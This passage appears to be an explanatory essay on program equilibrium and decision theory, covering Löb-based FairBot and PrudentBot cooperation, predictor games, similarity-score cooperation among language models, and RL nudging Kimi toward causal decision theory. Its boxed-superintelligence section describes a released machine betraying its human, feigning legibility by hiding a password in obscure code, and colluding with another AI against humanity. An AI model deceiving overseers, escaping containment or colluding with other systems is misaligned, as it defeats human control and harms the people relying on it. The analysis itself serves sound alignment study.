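1. Suppose that L has a proof. That is a proof that if L is provable, then P. The axioms can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together these two proofs give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
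3. Step 2 is exactly what L states, so the axioms have now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, P follows.

Suppose two people each write their own FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By their design, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If the axioms prove "A and B", they prove A and they prove B.
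3. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

None of these steps requires the programs to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms. One FairBot's axioms may include the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other's the claim that it is inconsistent, and they will still cooperate. The same argument works when a FairBot meets a grounded FairBot. If the axioms prove that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too, either immediately or by copying FairBot's move.

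The result depends on which move requires a proof. Two programs that cooperate by default, and defect only if they can prove that the other defects, will both defect. The proof uses the same four steps, with A and B now standing for "the first defects" and "the second defects".

A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if each FairBot checks every proof up to a large enough length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. These searches may still be far too long to run in practice.

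### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gives up $2. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot. For that test, PrudentBot uses an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because inconsistent axioms prove every statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own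 consistency.

The table shows what the program in each row wins against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 | $0 | $6 |
| DefectBot | $5 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| CliqueBot | $5 | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1 | $11 |
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 | $11 |
| PrudentBot | $5 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 | $13 |

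PrudentBot scores highest among these programs, but no program does best against every possible opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

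### Reading a program and sharing its computation

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot defects against it, so the two must run different computations. They still cooperate with each other. Each searches for a proof about what the other will do, so its move depends on the other's. This is similar to Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor's forecast depends on the player, except that here each side predicts the other.

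This link requires access to the opponent's source code. Without it, FairBot and PrudentBot would find no proofs and would both defect. Two copies of a TDT agent would still cooperate, as long as they knew they were copies.

Reading each other's code also lets players who reject TDT cooperate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that AI systems can cooperate causally by making their moves conditional on each other's code. Suppose a causal decision theorist must submit a program and expects the other player to submit PrudentBot. He should submit PrudentBot rather than DefectBot, because his choice physically affects what the other program reads, and PrudentBot will win him $3 instead of $1. Cooperation between programs is therefore not, by itself, evidence for TDT.

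The theories differ if the agent is itself the program and chooses after the exchange. A CDT agent treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects. If PrudentBot can prove this, it defects too. A TDT agent treats PrudentBot's search as depending on its own output. If PrudentBot can prove what the agent will do, the agent expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it cooperates. It also passes PrudentBot's second test, because it defects against programs that always defect.

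*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* includes a program whose reasoning is closer to TDT's. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Two such programs cooperate with each other. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, because the implication is trivially true there and the program never checks what would follow if it defected. A TDT agent compares both options, so it defects and takes the $5.

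### Thinking longer than the predictor

An opponent that reads the agent can respond only to what it manages to work out, so the agent can lose influence by being too hard to predict. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher described. The player has far more computing power than the Predictor. The Predictor can reason about the player only briefly, while the player can run the Predictor's whole calculation. The game might then go as follows:

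1. The player simulates the Predictor and learns what is in box B.
2. It now treats the contents as known. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way, so it takes both.
3. The Predictor doesn't need to follow all of this. It can see in a few steps that such a player will end up taking both boxes.
4. It leaves box B empty, and the player gets $1,000.

A player too slow for the first step might have won the million.

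*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the difficulty precise with two games between programs that search for proofs. The player first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, and so on through the lower payoffs. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In each game, one program uses Peano arithmetic and can search as long as it needs to. The other has a limit on the length of its proofs but uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

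| Player | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first game, the player can prove that the Predictor will forecast its choice correctly. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields the million, so it takes one box.

In the second game, the player can trace the Predictor's limited search to its end. If the forecast is "one box", the player finds a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the forecast is "both", it finds a proof that taking both yields $1,000 and no proof of anything better. The player takes both boxes in either case, and the Predictor can prove this in advance. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes a similar failure for programs that use idealised devices instead of limited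 searches.

One commenter suggested that the second player may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't tell it that the Predictor's axioms are consistent. But the player proves that taking one box would leave it with nothing, and never finds a proof that doing so would yield the million. An agent that relies on these proofs is in effect using a graph with no arrow from its output to the forecast.

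Vladimir Nesov describes this loss of influence in terms of instances, the places where an algorithm runs. He identifies the agent with the algorithm rather than with any one instance, and warns that an agent that thinks too much can lose some of its instances. A weak Predictor can run an algorithm that decides early, but not one that first simulates the Predictor at length. The agent can keep its influence by deciding how to act before it uses any knowledge of the forecast, even if it already has that knowledge. It still has to judge how early to decide, and it may know little about the Predictor.

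Being better at prediction can also be a disadvantage against people. In a game Slepnev proposed in 2011, a human and a program that can fully simulate her each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither wins anything. The human writes 9, expecting the program to predict this. If the program treats her 9 as fixed, its best reply is 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1.

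### A superintelligence in a box

Soares wrote his essay against a more hopeful view. Some people who know about these decision theories expect that a superintelligence following one would be friendly. They suggest that even if it wanted only paperclips, it might cooperate by leaving humanity a few stars. Soares replies that such an agent cooperates with a twin because it gets more paperclips that way. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a being called Omicron fills both boxes whatever the player will do, and the same agent takes both.

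He considers the most favourable case he can for a bargain. A human has the machine locked in a box and cannot be tricked or hacked, which Soares thinks wildly unrealistic. She offers to release it if it will later give humanity half of the universe. Let a be the chance that she releases a machine that would keep its word, and b the chance that she releases one that would betray her. Measured in universes, the machine can expect:

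Keep the bargain: a/2

Betray her: b

Keeping the bargain is better only if b is less than half of a. Suppose she reads the code and finds much of it obscure, but thinks it looks like the right kind of decision theory. She guesses she has a 50% chance of getting half the universe. That averages to a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what the next laboratory's machine will offer, so she opens the box. She would have made the same guess about a traitor that looked the same to her, so a equals b, and betrayal gives the machine twice as much.

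The machine has a reason to make itself easy to read, but Soares argues that it has a stronger reason to only appear so. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that the human doesn't understand and cooperate only with readers capable enough to find it, which would leave the human with nothing. He adds that if people could read a mind well enough to rule this out, they could probably build a machine that helped them without any bargain.

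The result depends on how well the human can read the machine. If she could tell the two kinds apart 90% of the time, a would be 0.9 and b would be 0.1, and the machine would do better by keeping its word (0.45 against 0.10). An earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), describes an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. If they cooperate exactly when they expect it to, the agent wins $2.70 on average by cooperating and $1.40 by defecting. A machine whose mind is unlike ours can therefore have a reason to cooperate with humans, but that reason comes from the humans' knowledge of the machine, and the machine's own decision theory cannot supply it.

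### Objections to Soares's argument

The most serious objection is that half of the universe is the wrong price. One commenter agreed that decision theory won't win humanity a large share, but thought it fairly likely that such a machine would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the people alive today. If humanity asks for a share s, keeping the bargain is worth a(1 − s), so the machine should keep it when

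(a − b)/a > s

The human needs to know less when the share is smaller. Soares estimates that a single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of what the machine could reach, so a tiny advantage in telling honest machines from traitors would seem to be enough.

He answers that the machine's choice depends on whether this human would have decided differently if this machine had been a traitor, not on a general ability to tell them apart. Once free, the machine can study what she examined and become almost certain that she looked in the wrong place. That is plausible if her inspection was careless. But the required certainty is about that of predicting eighty coin tosses in a row, and Soares offers it as a guess. His argument is much stronger against a claim to half the universe than against a claim to one star. Even the commenter who expected humanity to get a small share thought that hundreds of millions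 of people might die first.

Other readers looked for someone else who could pay:

- People in other branches of quantum physics, where humanity built a safe machine, might give some of their resources to paperclips in exchange for mercy here. Soares replied that they would face many possible machines, each wanting something different, and that they could spend the same resources on their own people. Another commenter valued additional people much less once there were already very many, which would make such a trade more attractive.
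- Aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from the machine. Soares thinks this possible, but it would depend on the aliens' kindness and not on the machine's decision theory.

A third party could also make humanity's position worse. Suppose that the human demands half of the universe from a machine that wants paperclips, and that the next laboratory's machine will want staples. One commenter pointed out that the staple machine could offer to turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips if the paperclip machine refused the human's terms and let the staple machine take over. The two machines might be able to verify this deal by reasoning about each other. The human can't take part, because she has no control over what the staple machine does.

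A commenter who had argued with Yudkowsky in the early days of TDT thought his position at the time implied that humans could cooperate with such agents in a single prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky replied that by "dumb" players he had meant ones that could still simulate others faithfully, and that he hadn't realised they were discussing humans. Another participant argued that humanity's decision to build a superintelligence doesn't depend on how the superintelligence will behave, which puts humanity in the place of the rock marked "cooperate".

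### Cooperating on a similarity score

An option between requiring identical code and requiring a full proof is to tell each player how similar the other is. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2023 design by Caspar Oesterheld and others in which the players submit policies and then receive a number that measures how far apart the policies are. A policy might be "cooperate if the difference is small". Two players who submit it both cooperate, and if one rewrites his policy to defect, his opponent sees a larger difference. Unlike with CliqueBot, a stray comment in the code need not prevent cooperation. A causal theorist can use this design too, because the policy he submits affects the number.

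The similarity scores that Kundu and colleagues gave to language models were different because a model's choice in the game could not change the score. To describe how the models reasoned, they defined a new kind of equilibrium in which all players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching.

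In their game, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier formula. At b = 0 the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes the others won't change their strategies. At b = 1 it gives the best strategy for exact copies.

Larger groups need much more similarity for the same guarantee. Kundu and colleagues proved that, with n players, an equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. When b is 0.95, the limit is 5% for two players and 62% for twenty. The language models also cooperated less when they faced more than one player. Some cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities, and three cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable.

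The researchers also computed scores from the models' real answers to various tests and let them play with those scores. A pair that always defects averages 1 point and a pair that always cooperates averages 2:

| Source of the score | Average points |
|---|---|
| Agreement on moral dilemmas | 1.73 |
| Agreement on personality questions | 1.71 |
| Agreement on Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 |
| Agreement on very hard exam questions | 1.02 |
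| Models' own ratings of each other | 1.40 to 1.80 |

The best of these scores recovered 70% to 80% of the possible gain, about as much as letting the models sign contracts. Answers about decision theory should better predict how a model will play, but scores based on answers about moral dilemmas and personality produced more cooperation. Some of the models also cooperated when the scores came from coin tosses, so their success is weak evidence that they can tell when another program's choice depends on theirs.

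Training can push a model towards EDT or CDT. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports the opposite effect from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Kimi played against a copy with the same weights and prompt. Each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

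If both copies cooperate with probability p, each averages p points, so the best common policy is always to cooperate. But whatever the other copy does, answering "defect" scores one point more than answering "cooperate". Training that rewards each answer separately therefore pushes p down. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that after this training, Kimi named causal decision theory about 25% of the time on one question about decision theory, up from 12%. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it said yes 18 times out of 20, having never said yes before the training. The trained model still said no every time when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, apparently because it persuaded itself that cooperation is rational.
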